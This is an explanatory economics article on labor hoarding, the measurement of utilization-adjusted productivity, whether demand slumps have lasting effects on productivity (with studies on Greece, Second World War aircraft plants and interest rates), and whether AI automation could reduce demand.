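Many firms shortened hours. A 2025 speech on the euro-area labor market, published by the Bank for International Settlements, attributes part of the drop in average hours to labor hoarding. Average hours were still 1 percent below their pre-pandemic level, or about four hours less per worker per quarter. Cyprus Mail's *Euro area wage growth to slow despite record low unemployment* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of firms adjust working hours when demand changes, and that hours have begun to rise again as hoarding declines.

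The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports the results so far, adjusting for Ireland, where the activities of multinational companies distort the data.

| Euro area, first quarter of 2026 | Change over one year | Change since early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Real output | +1.1% | +6.8% |
| Hours worked | +0.5% | +4.8% |
| Output per hour | +0.6% | +2.0% |
| Output per worker | +0.6% | +1.1% |

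Output per hour has grown by only 2 percent in seven years. Labor hoarding probably held it down in 2022 and 2023, but it can't explain most of the weakness that remains, because the ECB's indicator of hoarding was already close to normal by late 2025. If many underused workers had returned to full production since 2022, output per hour should have grown quickly, but it grew by only 0.6 percent over the latest year.

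### Automation and the cost of letting staff go

AI could make experienced staff easier to replace, which could change how employers respond to a slump. Neither Galí and van Rens nor Fernald and Wang studied automation, and their data end in 2015, so applying their reasoning to AI is an inference.

In the print shop, the owner keeps an underused technician because a replacement would cost $5,000 to hire and train. Suppose AI software can guide a new employee through most of the job, which cuts this cost to $1,000. If keeping the technician costs $300 a week, the owner now saves money by keeping her only if orders recover within about three weeks, instead of 16. He will be even less willing to wait if he expects software to take over her job within a year or two, because he may never need to replace her. In either case he cuts hours sooner, and output per hour falls less or even rises. Galí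 and van Rens propose the same mechanism for the 1980s, but with a different cause.

Automation could also have the opposite effect, depending on which jobs remain. In the earlier example, 200 of the shop's 800 hours were overhead, and a 10 percent drop in orders lowered output per hour by 2.7 percent. Suppose new machines and software cut the printing work from 600 hours to 200, while the manager, bookkeeper and cleaner still work 200. If orders then fall by 10 percent, the owner can cut only 20 of the 400 hours, and output per hour falls by 5.3 percent, about twice as much as before. If the machines and software did all the printing, leaving only the overhead staff, output per hour would fall by the full 10 percent.

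The same could happen in a company where a few engineers supervise many AI agents. It may need the same engineers whether the agents handle a million customer requests or half a million. These engineers may be expensive to recruit, which is another reason to keep them through a slump.

Researchers could test which effect is stronger by comparing firms that lose a similar share of their orders. For each percent of output lost, firms that use more AI should cut hours by more than other firms if automation mainly makes staff easier to let go, and by less if it mainly leaves overhead jobs. In the second case, their output per hour should also fall further.

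## How economists separate demand from technology

Idle machines lower measured TFP because statisticians count the machines a firm owns, not the hours they run. If a weaving mill cuts its output, staff hours and loom hours by 10 percent each, measured TFP falls by 4 percent when capital's share is 0.4. It wouldn't change if statisticians counted loom hours instead of looms.

To remove this effect, economists need to know how intensively firms use their machines and buildings (capital utilization) and how hard employees work, but few firms record either. In his 1957 paper on growth accounting, Robert Solow reduced the capital stock by the unemployment rate. He called this "undoubtedly wrong" but thought it was probably better than no correction, as Comin, Quintana and colleagues (2023) recall in *Revisiting Productivity Dynamics in Europe*. Other economists have used electricity consumption,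 which may track the use of heavy machinery but is a poor measure of activity in offices or of how hard people work.

### Hours per worker as a sign of utilization

The leading method today comes from *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Basu, Fernald and Kimball, 2004; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006). Hiring people and installing machines is slow and costly, so when orders rise, a manager first gets more out of the people and machines she has. She can ask for overtime, ask for a faster pace, or pay a premium for an evening shift so that the machines run longer. Each gets more expensive the more she relies on it, so the cheapest plan is to do some of each. When orders fall, she cuts back on all three. Employment statistics record overtime but not the pace of work or the running time of machines. Because all three rise and fall together, economists can use changes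 in hours per worker as a sign of changes in the other two.

Basu and his co-authors estimate the strength of this link with an equation for each industry:

dy = γ × dx + β × dh + dz

- *dy* is growth in the industry's output.
- *dx* is growth in its measured inputs, which are capital, hours of labor, energy and materials, weighted by their shares of cost.
- *γ* measures returns to scale. It is 1 if doubling all inputs doubles output.
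- *dh* is growth in hours per worker.
- *β* is the percentage by which output rises through harder work and longer machine time when hours per worker rise by 1 percent.
- *dz* is what remains, the estimate of growth in technology.

Hours per worker enter the equation twice, as part of measured labor in *dx* and as a proxy for unmeasured utilization in the second term.

An ordinary regression could give the wrong β, because technology affects how many hours firms need. Basu and colleagues therefore relied on changes in inputs that they could link to three outside events in the previous year: increases in the price of oil, growth in US defense spending, and unexpected changes in monetary policy. Using data on 29 US industries from 1949 to 1996, they estimated β at 1.34 for makers of durable goods, 2.13 for makers of non-durable goods, and 0.64 for industries outside manufacturing.

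Suppose furniture makers' output falls by 6 percent in a year and their measured inputs fall by 3 percent, partly because hours per worker fall by 1.5 percent. If γ is 1, TFP falls by 3 percent. Furniture is a durable good, so the estimated change in utilization is 1.34 × −1.5, or about −2 percent. Subtracting this from TFP growth gives an estimated change in technology of −1 percent, so the estimate attributes two thirds of the fall in TFP to people and machines doing less.

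The last step is to add up the industries, weighting each by its share of the economy's value added divided by one minus the share of energy and materials in its costs. If furniture makers produce 0.5 percent of value added and energy and materials make up half their costs, their weight is 1 percent. This weight is larger than their share of value added because a percentage gain in making furniture applies to the whole value of the furniture, including the wood.

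For the US private economy as a whole, the variance of the resulting technology series was only 55 percent of the variance of TFP. The main reason is that technology moved together across industries much less than TFP did, as we would expect if shared changes in demand had been raising and lowering utilization in many industries at once. Steadier technology within each industry doesn't explain the difference, since in manufacturing technology fluctuated more than TFP.

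Technology and utilization also affect each other. When technology improved by 1 percent, output didn't change in the first year, while hours worked fell by 0.6 percent and utilization fell by 0.4 percent. TFP rose by only 0.44 percent that year and by another 0.76 percent the next. A likely reason is that firms didn't cut their prices at once, so they sold about as much as before and needed less labor and machine time to make it. Basu and colleagues cite Marchetti and Nucci's study of Italian firms, in which better technology reduced input use only at firms that rarely changed their prices.

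TFP therefore tracks technology poorly over short periods and better over long ones. In the same estimates, technology accounted for 18 percent of the unexpected variation in TFP within the year, 56 percent after one more year and 76 percent after ten. The 18 percent figure is low partly because utilization falls when technology improves, so changes in demand do not account for all of the other 82 percent.

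### The quarterly series

Governments and investors don't want to wait years for industry data. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, describes a faster version, which the San Francisco Fed publishes. Quarterly data on each industry's materials don't exist, so Fernald can't estimate the full equation every quarter. He takes each industry's β from annual data, multiplies it by the latest change in that industry's hours per worker, and adds up the results:

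change in utilization = sum over industries of (weight × β × growth in hours per worker)

utilization-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − change in utilization

If TFP falls by 2 percent in a year and the sum is −1.5 percent, adjusted TFP falls by 0.5 percent. The two series can also move in opposite directions. Over the year to mid-2026, TFP rose while adjusted TFP fell.

The quarterly version leaves out several parts of the annual method. It assumes constant returns to scale and perfect competition, and it doesn't correct for shifts of labor and capital between industries where their productivity differs. The effects it doesn't correct for remain in the adjusted series and can look like changes in technology.

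Fernald also filters the data on hours per worker so that only swings lasting between two quarters and eight years count as changes in utilization. The filter removes slower changes because the work week can shrink over decades for reasons unrelated to demand, such as the spread of part-time work. But if demand stays weak for fifteen years and employers keep the work week short, the filter will treat much of the reduction as part of the trend. The lost output then lowers adjusted TFP and looks like slower technical progress, so the series is better suited to an ordinary recession than to a long depression.

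### Whether TFP responds to events unrelated to technology

In 1990 Robert Hall proposed a test of whether TFP measures technology. The test doesn't require estimating utilization. If TFP does measure technology, events unrelated to technology shouldn't predict it. For example, higher military spending brings a boot factory more orders but doesn't improve its sewing machines, so the factory's TFP shouldn't change. Hall found that TFP in US industries did move with such events. Charles Evans reported in 1992 that the money supply, interest rates and government spending all helped predict TFP for the whole US economy, and he attributed between a quarter and a half of its unexpected variation to demand.

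These results show that TFP reflects more than technology, but changes in utilization aren't the only possible reason. The boot factory may also have overhead that doesn't grow with output, like the print shop's, which gives it economies of scale even if nobody works harder. Basu and colleagues included both explanations in their equation, so they could compare them. The typical industry seemed to have increasing returns when they left out hours per worker, with a median γ of 1.12, but the median fell to 1.00 when they included hours. Most of what looked like economies of scale was therefore probably a change in utilization.

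Other methods test whether the adjusted series behaves like technology. Francis and Ramey (2005), in *Is the technology driven real business cycle hypothesis dead*, note that three very different approaches all find that better technology reduces labor input at first. One is the method of Basu and colleagues, another uses patents and research spending, and the third, by Jordi Galí, assumes that only technology can change output per hour in the long run. The agreement is reassuring, but researchers who used Galí's method with the level of hours per person instead of its growth have found the opposite. His assumption also fails if a slump does lasting damage to productivity.

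### Evidence from 77 industries

Molnárová and Reiter (2022), in *Technology, demand, and productivity*, built a model of 77 US industries that buy from and sell to each other, then looked for the mix of shocks that best reproduced US data from 1960 to 2005. The shocks are changes in demand or technology, either across the whole economy or in a single industry. In the model, a loss of customers lowers measured productivity because workers put in less effort when they work shorter hours and because firms have fixed costs.

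The model fit the data best with no economy-wide technology shocks. Changes in aggregate demand explained most of the fluctuations in national output and productivity. Technology mattered only through improvements and setbacks specific to individual industries. These explained much of the change in those industries' productivity and a significant part of the change in national productivity.

A general decline in technology and a general loss of customers look much alike in national data. Molnárová and Reiter therefore compared how closely productivity in different industries moved together, and how large each industry's swings were relative to the national swings. Their results fit the finding by Basu and colleagues that technology moves together across industries much less than TFP does.

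The result depends on what counts as demand. The model's only economy-wide demand shock is a change in the gap between the central bank's interest rate and the rate that households receive. This shock can represent almost anything that makes people everywhere spend less at the same time, including a banking crisis that also disrupts production. So the finding that economy-wide technology shocks are unimportant seems safer than the conclusion that everything else comes from changes in consumers' willingness to spend.

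The model also offers a partial explanation for why US productivity became less procyclical after the mid-1980s. When Molnárová and Reiter made demand shocks smaller after 1984 and changed nothing else, the model's correlation between TFP and hours worked fell from 0.49 to 0.11, about half the actual decline.

### Asking firms about their spare capacity

Hours per worker are a good sign of utilization only if they change for the same reasons as effort and machine use. Comin and colleagues found that in Europe they often don't. France introduced a 35-hour work week through laws in 1998 and 2000, and a new government weakened the rules from 2002. Average hours fell and then rose because of these legal changes. Under the usual method, this would look like a fall and then a recovery in utilization.

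In Spain, hours per worker rose in the recession after 2007, when firms were losing customers. Most of the workers whom Spanish employers dismissed were temporary or part-time, and these groups' share of employment fell from about 33 percent in 2006 to 26 percent in 2010. If a firm has ten employees who work 40 hours a week and five who work 20, the average is 33.3 hours. Dismissing two of the part-timers raises the average to 35.4. An economist who saw only this average would conclude that the firm had become busier.

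Comin and colleagues instead used surveys in which firms in Germany, Spain, France, Italy and the United Kingdom estimate what percentage of their capacity they are using. With data from 1995 to 2018, they estimated how strongly TFP moved with these answers, using changes that came from monetary policy, oil prices, financial conditions and uncertainty. They then subtracted the effect of utilization from TFP. The standard methods show TFP collapsing in the financial and debt crises and then recovering quickly, while the new measure shows only a slight, gradual fall. For the United States, using surveys instead of hours made almost no difference, so hours per worker appear to be an adequate indicator of utilization there.

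Part of the change in the European results comes from how the researchers treated profits. Suppose a firm spends 60 percent of its revenue on labor and 30 percent on capital, and keeps 10 percent as profit. The standard method counts the profit as a payment to capital, which gives labor a weight of 0.6 and capital a weight of 0.4. Weights based on actual costs are 0.67 and 0.33. If output falls by 8 percent, hours fall by 9 percent and the capital stock doesn't change, TFP falls by 2.6 percent with the first set of weights and by 2 percent with the second. In a slump, firms cut labor faster than they scrap machines, so giving too much weight to capital makes the loss of efficiency look larger.

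Surveys have weaknesses too. They cover manufacturing better than services, so Comin and colleagues had to fill in some of the data for service industries. Managers may also interpret the questions differently. They are meant to compare current output with what the plant could make now if it were fully busy. If they compare it with their best past month instead, a real loss of efficiency will look like low utilization, and the adjustment will wrongly remove some of that loss from measured productivity. Matthew Shapiro made an older criticism, that the US capacity figures added almost no information to the production figures, and the Federal Reserve later changed its method in response.

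### Greece after 2007

Greece's output per person fell by about 20 percent between 2007 and 2017, a much larger fall than in any recent US recession. *The Macroeconomics of the Greek Depression* (Chodorow-Reich, Karabarbounis and Kekre, 2023) measures how much of this was a fall in TFP and builds a model to explain it. The table shows changes over the ten years relative to earlier growth trends, in log points. The first three columns are per person.

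| | Output | Hours worked | Capital | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −40 | −14 | −16 | −24 |
| Model | −34 | −16 | −27 | −14 |
| Model if firms can't change utilization | −24 | −17 | −26 | −2 |

TFP fell 24 log points relative to its trend, which left it about 21 percent below that trend. The trend was growth of 0.7 percent a year, so TFP itself fell by about 16 percent. The model reproduces 14 of the 24 points, but 12 of those disappear if firms can't change how intensively they use their workers and machines. Lower utilization therefore accounts for about half of the measured fall.

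The evidence on utilization comes from surveys in which manufacturers reported how much of their capacity they were using and service firms reported how much more business they could handle with their existing resources. Both measures of utilization dropped sharply between 2007 and 2012 and stayed low. When Chodorow-Reich and colleagues subtracted utilization from TFP, the remainder fluctuated during the depression without a clear trend.

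The researchers had to make assumptions where the surveys had gaps. For example, TFP in Greece's large shipping industry fell by almost 70 percent as world trade slumped and owners left ships idle. The researchers assumed that all of this fall came from lower utilization, which is plausible for idle ships.

Weak demand was also only part of the reason utilization fell. In the model, higher taxes account for about 6 of the 14 points by which TFP falls. Running a machine longer wears it out faster, so owners have less reason to do it when the government takes more of the income. Weaker foreign demand, cuts in government spending and households' fear of losing income together account for about 6 more points. By this estimate, changes in demand explain roughly a quarter of the 24-point fall in measured TFP. Removing sticky prices from the model still left a 14-point fall in TFP, so they were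 not essential to the result.

By contrast, Papageorgiou and Tsiaras (2021), in *The Greek Great Depression from a neoclassical perspective*, found that the fall in TFP, which they treated as coming from outside their model, was crucial for explaining the depression. Their model reproduced the timing of the depression fairly well but was less successful with the size of the fall in output and labor. However, the standard neoclassical model has no idle machines, so lower utilization would appear in it as worse technology. The survey answers favor the account based on utilization, at least for a large part of the fall in TFP.

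### Losses that the adjustment misses

When a restaurant serves 70 diners instead of 100 with the same staff on the same shifts, hours per worker don't change. The standard adjustment is then zero, and the whole 30 percent fall in measured productivity counts as worse technology. Economists use models of customer search to try to deal with this case. In the estimates by Basu and colleagues, β was smallest outside manufacturing and statistically significant there only at the 10 percent level, which suggests that hours are a weaker sign of utilization in those industries. The same problem could affect highly automated businesses, where the remaining staff may work their usual hours at any level of demand.

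Demand can also change productivity by moving sales between firms. Suppose a maker of branded shirts produces $60 of shirts per hour of work, a maker of plain shirts produces $40, and each uses 50 hours. Their combined output is $5,000. In a slump, some customers switch to plain shirts, and 10 hours of work move from the first firm to the second. At unchanged prices, the same 100 hours now produce $4,800 of shirts, so productivity has fallen by 4 percent, even though neither firm has become worse at making shirts. Because everyone still works full time, an adjustment based on hours per worker wouldn't remove any of the fall.

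David Baqaee, Emmanuel Farhi and Kunal Sangani proposed a reason this might happen regularly. When costs fall in a slump, high-markup firms tend to pass on less of the saving to customers than low-markup firms do. Their products become relatively expensive, and they lose sales to low-markup firms, whose output is worth less per unit of input, which lowers average productivity. In a boom the opposite happens. But a slump can also raise average productivity by closing the least efficient firms, so the overall effect of reallocation could be positive or negative.

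The effect of shifts between US industries seems to be procyclical. Basu and colleagues found that booms draw labor and capital into durable manufacturing, where they add more to output, and slumps push them out again. The correlation between TFP and hours worked was −0.3 after they corrected only for utilization, and −0.48 after they also removed the effects of reallocation. The quarterly series corrects only for utilization. In Greece, by contrast, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that shifts between industries played a small role, though this doesn't rule out shifts between firms in the same industry.

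Finally, the estimates change after publication. In *Differences in Quarterly Utilization-Adjusted TFP by Vintage*, Sims compared successive versions of Fernald's series and found that the latest one at the time had a correlation of less than 0.6 with earlier ones. It was also more weakly related to output and more negatively related to hours worked. One reason may be that Fernald adopted new estimates of the industry coefficients in March 2014. The underlying data also change. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) points out that output per hour combines separate figures for spending, prices and hours, all subject to error and revision. Adjusted TFP adds estimates of capital, labor quality and utilization, so a fall of half a percent in a single year could easily disappear in a later version.

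## Whether a temporary fall in demand can lower productivity for years

When customers return, firms put idle staff and machines back to work and recover the productivity lost while they were idle. But a slump can also cause firms to delay improvements, which can keep productivity lower than it would otherwise have been after the slump ends.

Suppose each employee of a mortgage office processes one application an hour. Applications fall by 20 percent, but the owner keeps everyone on full hours, so output per hour drops to 0.8. She also postpones buying AI software that would let each employee process 1.25 an hour. A year later the customers are back and output per hour returns to 1, its level before the slump, but with the software the office could have done the same work in a fifth fewer hours. We can see a lasting loss only by comparing productivity with what it would have been without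 the slump, which nobody observes.

People who are unemployed for a long time may also lose skills, which can lower productivity for years. But this doesn't help answer whether weak demand can have the same effect when workers' skills stay the same.

### Investment, adoption, research and learning

A firm with idle machines has little reason to buy more. If it postpones investment, its workers later have less capital per hour worked, which lowers labor productivity. This doesn't lower TFP unless the machines it didn't buy would have been better in ways that the capital figures don't capture. Slower adoption of new technology, as in the mortgage office, can lower both labor productivity and TFP. Firms may also cut research, because a new product is worth less if they expect to sell fewer units of it, and this can lower both measures too.

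Firms may also learn by producing. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of making a particular airplane model in a particular plant falls as the plant makes more of them, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer explain. In symbols:

cost per plane = a × N^(−b)

Here *N* is the number of planes made so far, *a* is the cost of the first one, and *b* is the speed of learning. Suppose labor is the only cost and *b* is 0.32, so that each doubling of *N* cuts the hours per plane by 20 percent. A plant that has made 1,000 planes expects to make another 1,000 this year, but orders fall and it makes only 500. At the end of the year, its output per hour is about 9 percent lower than it would have been. If orders then return to 1,000 a year, the gap shrinks to 6 percent after one more year and keeps shrinking, because the missing 500 planes become a smaller share of the total.

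Lafond and colleagues note that people often treat this relationship as causal and use it to justify public support for an industry. But efficient plants tend to win more orders, so the relationship could partly reflect the effect of productivity on production.

### A model of delayed adoption

Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, built a model in which weak demand slows both adoption and research. A technology in the model is a new type of input, and using more types raises the output that firms get from the same labor and capital. The main parts are:

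- *Z* is the number of technologies that exist, and *A* is the number in use.
- *λ* is the share of unused technologies that firms bring into use each quarter.
- *φ* is the share of technologies that don't become obsolete in a quarter.
- *θ* stands for all other influences on TFP.

A next quarter = φ × [A + λ × (Z − A)]

TFP = θ × A^0.35

A slump begins when households want to hold more safe assets and therefore spend less. Many firms don't cut their prices at once, so they sell and produce less, and their profits fall. The main advantage of adopting a technology now instead of later is the profit it earns in the meantime. When that profit is low, firms employ fewer skilled people to put new technologies into use, and λ falls. A central bank would normally cut interest rates in response, but if rates are already near zero, as they were after 2008, it can't cut them much further, and adoption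 falls more.

Suppose firms use 1,000 technologies and another 620 are waiting to be adopted. With the researchers' values, firms adopt 5 percent of the waiting technologies, or 31, in a normal quarter, and 2 percent of all technologies become obsolete. The number in use, *A*, then grows by about 1 percent. If weak sales lower the adoption rate, λ, to 4 percent for a year while invention continues as before, *A* ends the year about 2 percent below its normal path and TFP about 0.8 percent below. Once λ returns to 5 percent, half of the gap closes in about two years, because the technologies firms put off adopting are still available.

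Cutting research does less damage in this model, but the damage is permanent because new inventions build on earlier ones. If firms employ 10 percent fewer researchers for a year, they create about 4 percent fewer new technologies that year, and TFP ends up about 0.16 percent lower.

Anzoategui and colleagues estimated the model with US data. TFP fell by about 8 percentage points relative to its trend between 2005 and 2015, and they attribute about 6 of those points to slower growth in *A*. Weak demand explains only part of those 6 points, because between 2005 and 2007 the main cause was that research had become less productive. After 2007, the shock to demand caused almost all of the decline in *A*.

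No US data series measures spending on technology adoption, so the researchers had to infer adoption from the rest of the model. They checked the result against the spread of 26 production technologies, such as computer-aided design and shuttleless looms, through British and American industry between 1947 and 2003. When GDP was 1 percent above trend, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grew about 3.7 percentage points a year faster. The model's figure is 1.9 points, so it doesn't seem to exaggerate how much adoption depends on the business cycle. In Britain, three business uses of the internet spread about three quarters more slowly than average in 2009.

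This evidence shows that adoption slows in recessions, but a lack of customers may not be the only reason. The model's demand shock also makes investment more expensive to finance, and its estimated size moves closely with the gap between corporate and government bond yields. Some firms may have wanted new technology and expected enough sales to justify it, but couldn't get a loan.

The length of the slump seems to matter too. Among four US technologies with records from 1981 to 2003, adoption was slowest in the deep recession of 1981–82. But Anzoategui and colleagues see no tangible effect of that recession on later productivity. They attribute this to a quick recovery, helped by government spending and monetary policy. Delaying adoption by a year or so may do little harm if firms then catch up.

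*Stagnation Traps* (Benigno and Fornaro, 2018), by contrast, presents a model in which a slump can become permanent. People who expect slow growth spend less, and the central bank can't offset this because interest rates are already at zero. Firms' profits are then too low to justify much innovation, so growth is slow, as people expected. The paper shows that this is possible in theory but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

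### Aircraft plants in the Second World War

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which demand rose faster than plants could easily expand. US military spending on aircraft peaked at 10 percent of prewar GDP, in an economy already close to full employment.

Simply comparing plants with many and few orders would be misleading, because the government favored plants that it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki found that plants with more accumulated production had already been more productive the previous year, so earlier estimates of learning curves probably partly reversed cause and effect.

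To avoid this, Ilzetzki predicted demand for each plant's aircraft from how many aircraft of the same broad type, such as bombers or trainers, all other plants were making. For example, the military wanted more transport planes when it was preparing to invade Italy, whether or not any particular transport plant had become more efficient.

The study also had an unusually good measure of output. Each month, plants reported how many hours of direct labor had gone into the last plane they delivered, including work on outsourced parts, a figure that price changes can't affect. Ilzetzki followed each model at each plant separately, so a switch to larger planes wouldn't look like a loss of productivity. For TFP, Ilzetzki measured capital by the floor space in use and adjusted for the number of shifts. The table shows estimates from the 2024 appendix of the effect of a 1 percent increase in demand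 12 months later.

| Plants | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Average plant | +0.51% | +0.50% |
| Plants that used their capital less intensively early in the war | +0.28% | +0.27% |
| Plants that used their capital more intensively early in the war | +0.52% | +0.50% |

Busy plants had more to gain from better methods. Suppose a new method costs $120,000 and saves 100,000 hours of work. At a wage of $1 an hour, it saves only $100,000 and isn't worth adopting, but if the plant is paying time and a half for overtime, it saves $150,000 and is. Many plants replaced handwork with assembly lines, sent more work to smaller feeder plants, and tried to reduce absenteeism. Newspapers and company reports suggest that plants that produced more were more likely to adopt new methods, but only if they had started the war with high utilization.

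The result depends heavily on how Ilzetzki predicted demand. An ordinary regression gives an effect of only about 0.02 percent. One possible reason is that officials steered orders toward areas with spare workers, where plants may have been less productive.

We also can't reverse the estimate and conclude that losing 1 percent of demand lowers TFP by half a percent. A plant that has built an assembly line won't go back to handwork when orders fall, although its managers may feel less pressure to make the next improvement. Even the less busy plants in the study were busier than was normal in peacetime, so none of them resembles a factory short of customers.

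The detailed records ended with the war, so Ilzetzki couldn't check how long the gains lasted. But among plants that had started with high utilization, those that produced more during the war patented more in the following decade. Ilzetzki also cites Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who found that US military spending has long-lasting effects and encourages innovation and private investment.

### Lasting effects of higher interest rates

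Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Have Long-Run Effects?*, looked for lasting effects of interest rate changes in 17 advanced economies from 1900 to 2015, leaving out the world wars. Central banks often raise rates in response to their own economy, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the increase from those of the conditions that prompted it. The researchers therefore used countries that tied their currency to a larger country's. When the larger country raised its rates, the smaller one had to follow, whether or not this suited its economy.

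Twelve years after an unexpected increase of 1 percentage point, GDP was about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Capital was about 4 percent lower and TFP about 3 percent lower, but hours worked had returned to their earlier path. If capital's share is one third, lower capital accounts for about 1.3 points of the lost output, and lower TFP accounts for most of the rest. Because hours recovered, the lower TFP is less likely to be just idle time, though hours alone can't rule that out.

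These effects appeared only after interest rate increases. Cuts raised output for a few years at most, so a later boom may not repair the damage from a slump. In the full paper, *The Long-Run Effects of Monetary Policy* (2020, revised 2024), Jordà and colleagues extend several other studies over longer periods and find similarly persistent effects.

It isn't clear why interest rate increases and cuts have different effects. If investment were the reason, we would expect firms to reduce investment more after a rate increase than they raise it after a rate cut. Kurt (2024), in *Asymmetric Effects of Monetary Policy on Firms*, found no significant difference of this kind in US data from 1980 to 2019, although rate increases had larger effects on employment and sales. Higher rates also make borrowing more expensive for firms that haven't lost customers, so these estimates combine the effects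 of weak demand and costly credit.

### How a slump could raise productivity

When less productive firms close in a slump, the resulting rise in average productivity can last. Suppose a town has two bakeries with equal staff, one making 20 loaves an hour per worker and the other 12. If the second closes and its bakers later find work at the first, the town's average could rise from 16 to 20 and stay there after demand recovers.

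Closures during a slump raise average productivity only if the least efficient firms are the ones that close. In the Colombian plants that Kumar and Zhang studied, unexpected demand predicted closures better than productivity did. A slump could also close efficient young firms that haven't yet built up customers or savings.

Firms also lose less business by reorganizing during a quiet period. A bakery that has to shut for a week to install new ovens loses fewer sales in a slump than in a boom. This seems to conflict with the aircraft study, but both could be true, because being busy increases both the gain from better methods and the business lost while introducing them. For research, the incentive to cut back in a slump seems to be stronger. Anzoategui and colleagues report that US companies' research spending tends to fall in recessions. From its peak in 1998–2000 to 2002, it fell in 19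 of the 29 highest-spending sectors.

### Separating the effects of a recession from an earlier slowdown

Productivity may also be low after a recession for reasons unrelated to the recession. Suppose productivity growth slows from 2 to 1 percent a year in 2005 because there are fewer good inventions, and a recession follows in 2008. An economist who extends the old 2 percent trend from 2008 to 2015 will find a gap of about 7 percent and may blame the recession for the whole gap. Fernald raises this objection to blaming the financial crisis for the US slowdown, which began around 2004 or 2005.

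The possible explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | When productivity changes | After hours and utilization recover | Places with a deeper slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle staff and machines | During the slump | It returns to its earlier path | They fall further, then recover |
| Slower adoption | During and after the slump | It stays low until firms catch up | They lag for years |
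| Less research | Some years later | It stays low | They differ little if firms everywhere use the same inventions |
| An earlier slowdown | Before the slump | It stays low | They differ little |
| Closure of weak firms | During the slump | It stays higher | They gain more |

Data on individual firms can also help distinguish slower invention from slower adoption. Slower invention should hold back the most advanced firms along with the rest, while slower adoption should let them pull ahead. Anzoategui and colleagues cite research by Andrews and others, which found that in advanced economies the gap between leading firms and the rest widened during the 2008–2009 recession. This fits slower adoption, though leading firms might also have pulled ahead because they lost fewer customers.

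For the United States, the timing suggests that an earlier slowdown and the recession both contributed. The interest-rate study is less vulnerable to Fernald's objection because it covers many countries and dates, but it can't separate the effects of weak demand from those of costly credit. The aircraft study isolates demand better, but only for a boom. A more direct test would follow firms with similar access to credit through a slump and compare those that lost many customers with those that lost few. If weak demand delays the adoption of new technology, the firms that lost many customers should still be using older technology and producing fewer units per hour after their orders have recovered.

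## Whether automation could reduce the demand for what it produces

Weak demand can slow the adoption of new technology. Some economists and investors worry about the opposite sequence, in which firms adopt AI so quickly that they lose customers. People who lose their jobs to software buy less, so companies that cut their payrolls may have trouble selling what they make. The argument has three premises:

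1. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of companies and machines.
2. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do.
3. No other spending fills the gap.

If all three hold, firms can't sell everything they could produce. Some goods then go unsold, or firms never make them.

Suppose a country with no government or foreign trade produces $1,000 billion a year. Workers earn $600 billion and spend 95 percent of it, while owners earn $400 billion and spend half. Consumption is $770 billion, and firms invest the other $230 billion. Automation then moves $100 billion from workers to owners. Consumption falls by $45 billion, not $100 billion, because owners spend half of what they gain:

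fall in consumption = income moved × (workers' spending share − owners' spending share)

Automation also raises capacity. If the country can now produce $1,050 billion and the extra $50 billion goes to owners, consumption at full production is $750 billion. Firms would have to invest $300 billion to use the rest, which is $70 billion more than before.

### Labor's share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, US workers received 52.7 percent of the value of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits, the lowest labor share in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1947. This supports the premise that income has moved away from workers, but it doesn't show that automation, let alone AI, caused the shift. The decline began well before generative AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites a different series, in which labor's share of the US economy fell from 67.8 percent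 in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019.

Workers' total earnings can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If output grows from $1,000 billion to $1,200 billion while labor's share falls from 60 to 52 percent, workers earn $624 billion instead of $600 billion. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would lower the labor share but raise average wages. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US hourly compensation rose by 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. Workers could buy slightly more, so the argument that automation weakens demand has to be that their spending grows too slowly to keep up with what firms can produce, not that their purchasing power collapses.

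Income can also move to owners for a long time without output collapsing. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person rose but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks another pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. Both economies have grown a great deal since, so other spending must have made up for much of what workers didn't buy.

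### A growth model in which part of potential output has no buyers

Standard growth models rule out a lasting lack of demand by assuming that firms invest whatever households save. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, dropped this assumption. In their model, firms make final goods from intermediate products and from a "human service" that workers and AI provide together. The sold share, λ, is the part of potential output that reaches customers:

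effective output = λ × potential output

Firms expect some of their output to be hard to sell, so they use up a share of it, 1 − λ, on promotion and sell the rest, leaving no unsold inventory. When λ falls, effective output per hour grows more slowly than potential output per hour. For example, if potential output per hour rises by 3 percent in a year and the share sold falls from 95 to 94 percent, effective output per hour rises by only 1.9 percent.

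AI lowers the sold share in this model because of two assumptions about saving. Workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of financial assets and the providers of AI consume nothing. And investment depends on how many new products enter the market, not on how much owners save. Total demand is then:

demand = investment / (1 − labor's share of income)

An investment of $100 supports $160 of demand when labor's share is 37.5 percent, but only $133 when that share falls to 25 percent.

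The result also requires AI and labor to be close substitutes. Labor's share in the model is:

labor's share = [β / (1 + α)] / [β + (1 − β) × (L / A)^ρ]

Here *L* is labor, *A* is AI services, β is the weight on labor in producing the human service, and α is the weight on intermediate products in producing final goods. The elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 + ρ), measures how readily firms switch between labor and AI when their relative cost changes. If β is one half, α is one third, and firms start with equal amounts of labor and AI, labor's share starts at 37.5 percent. If the amount of AI then quadruples and the elasticity is 2, labor's share falls to 25 percent. If the elasticity is instead 0.5, labor's share rises to 60 percent, because workers become scarcer relative to the AI services they complement. In that case, demand would grow faster than it would have without AI.

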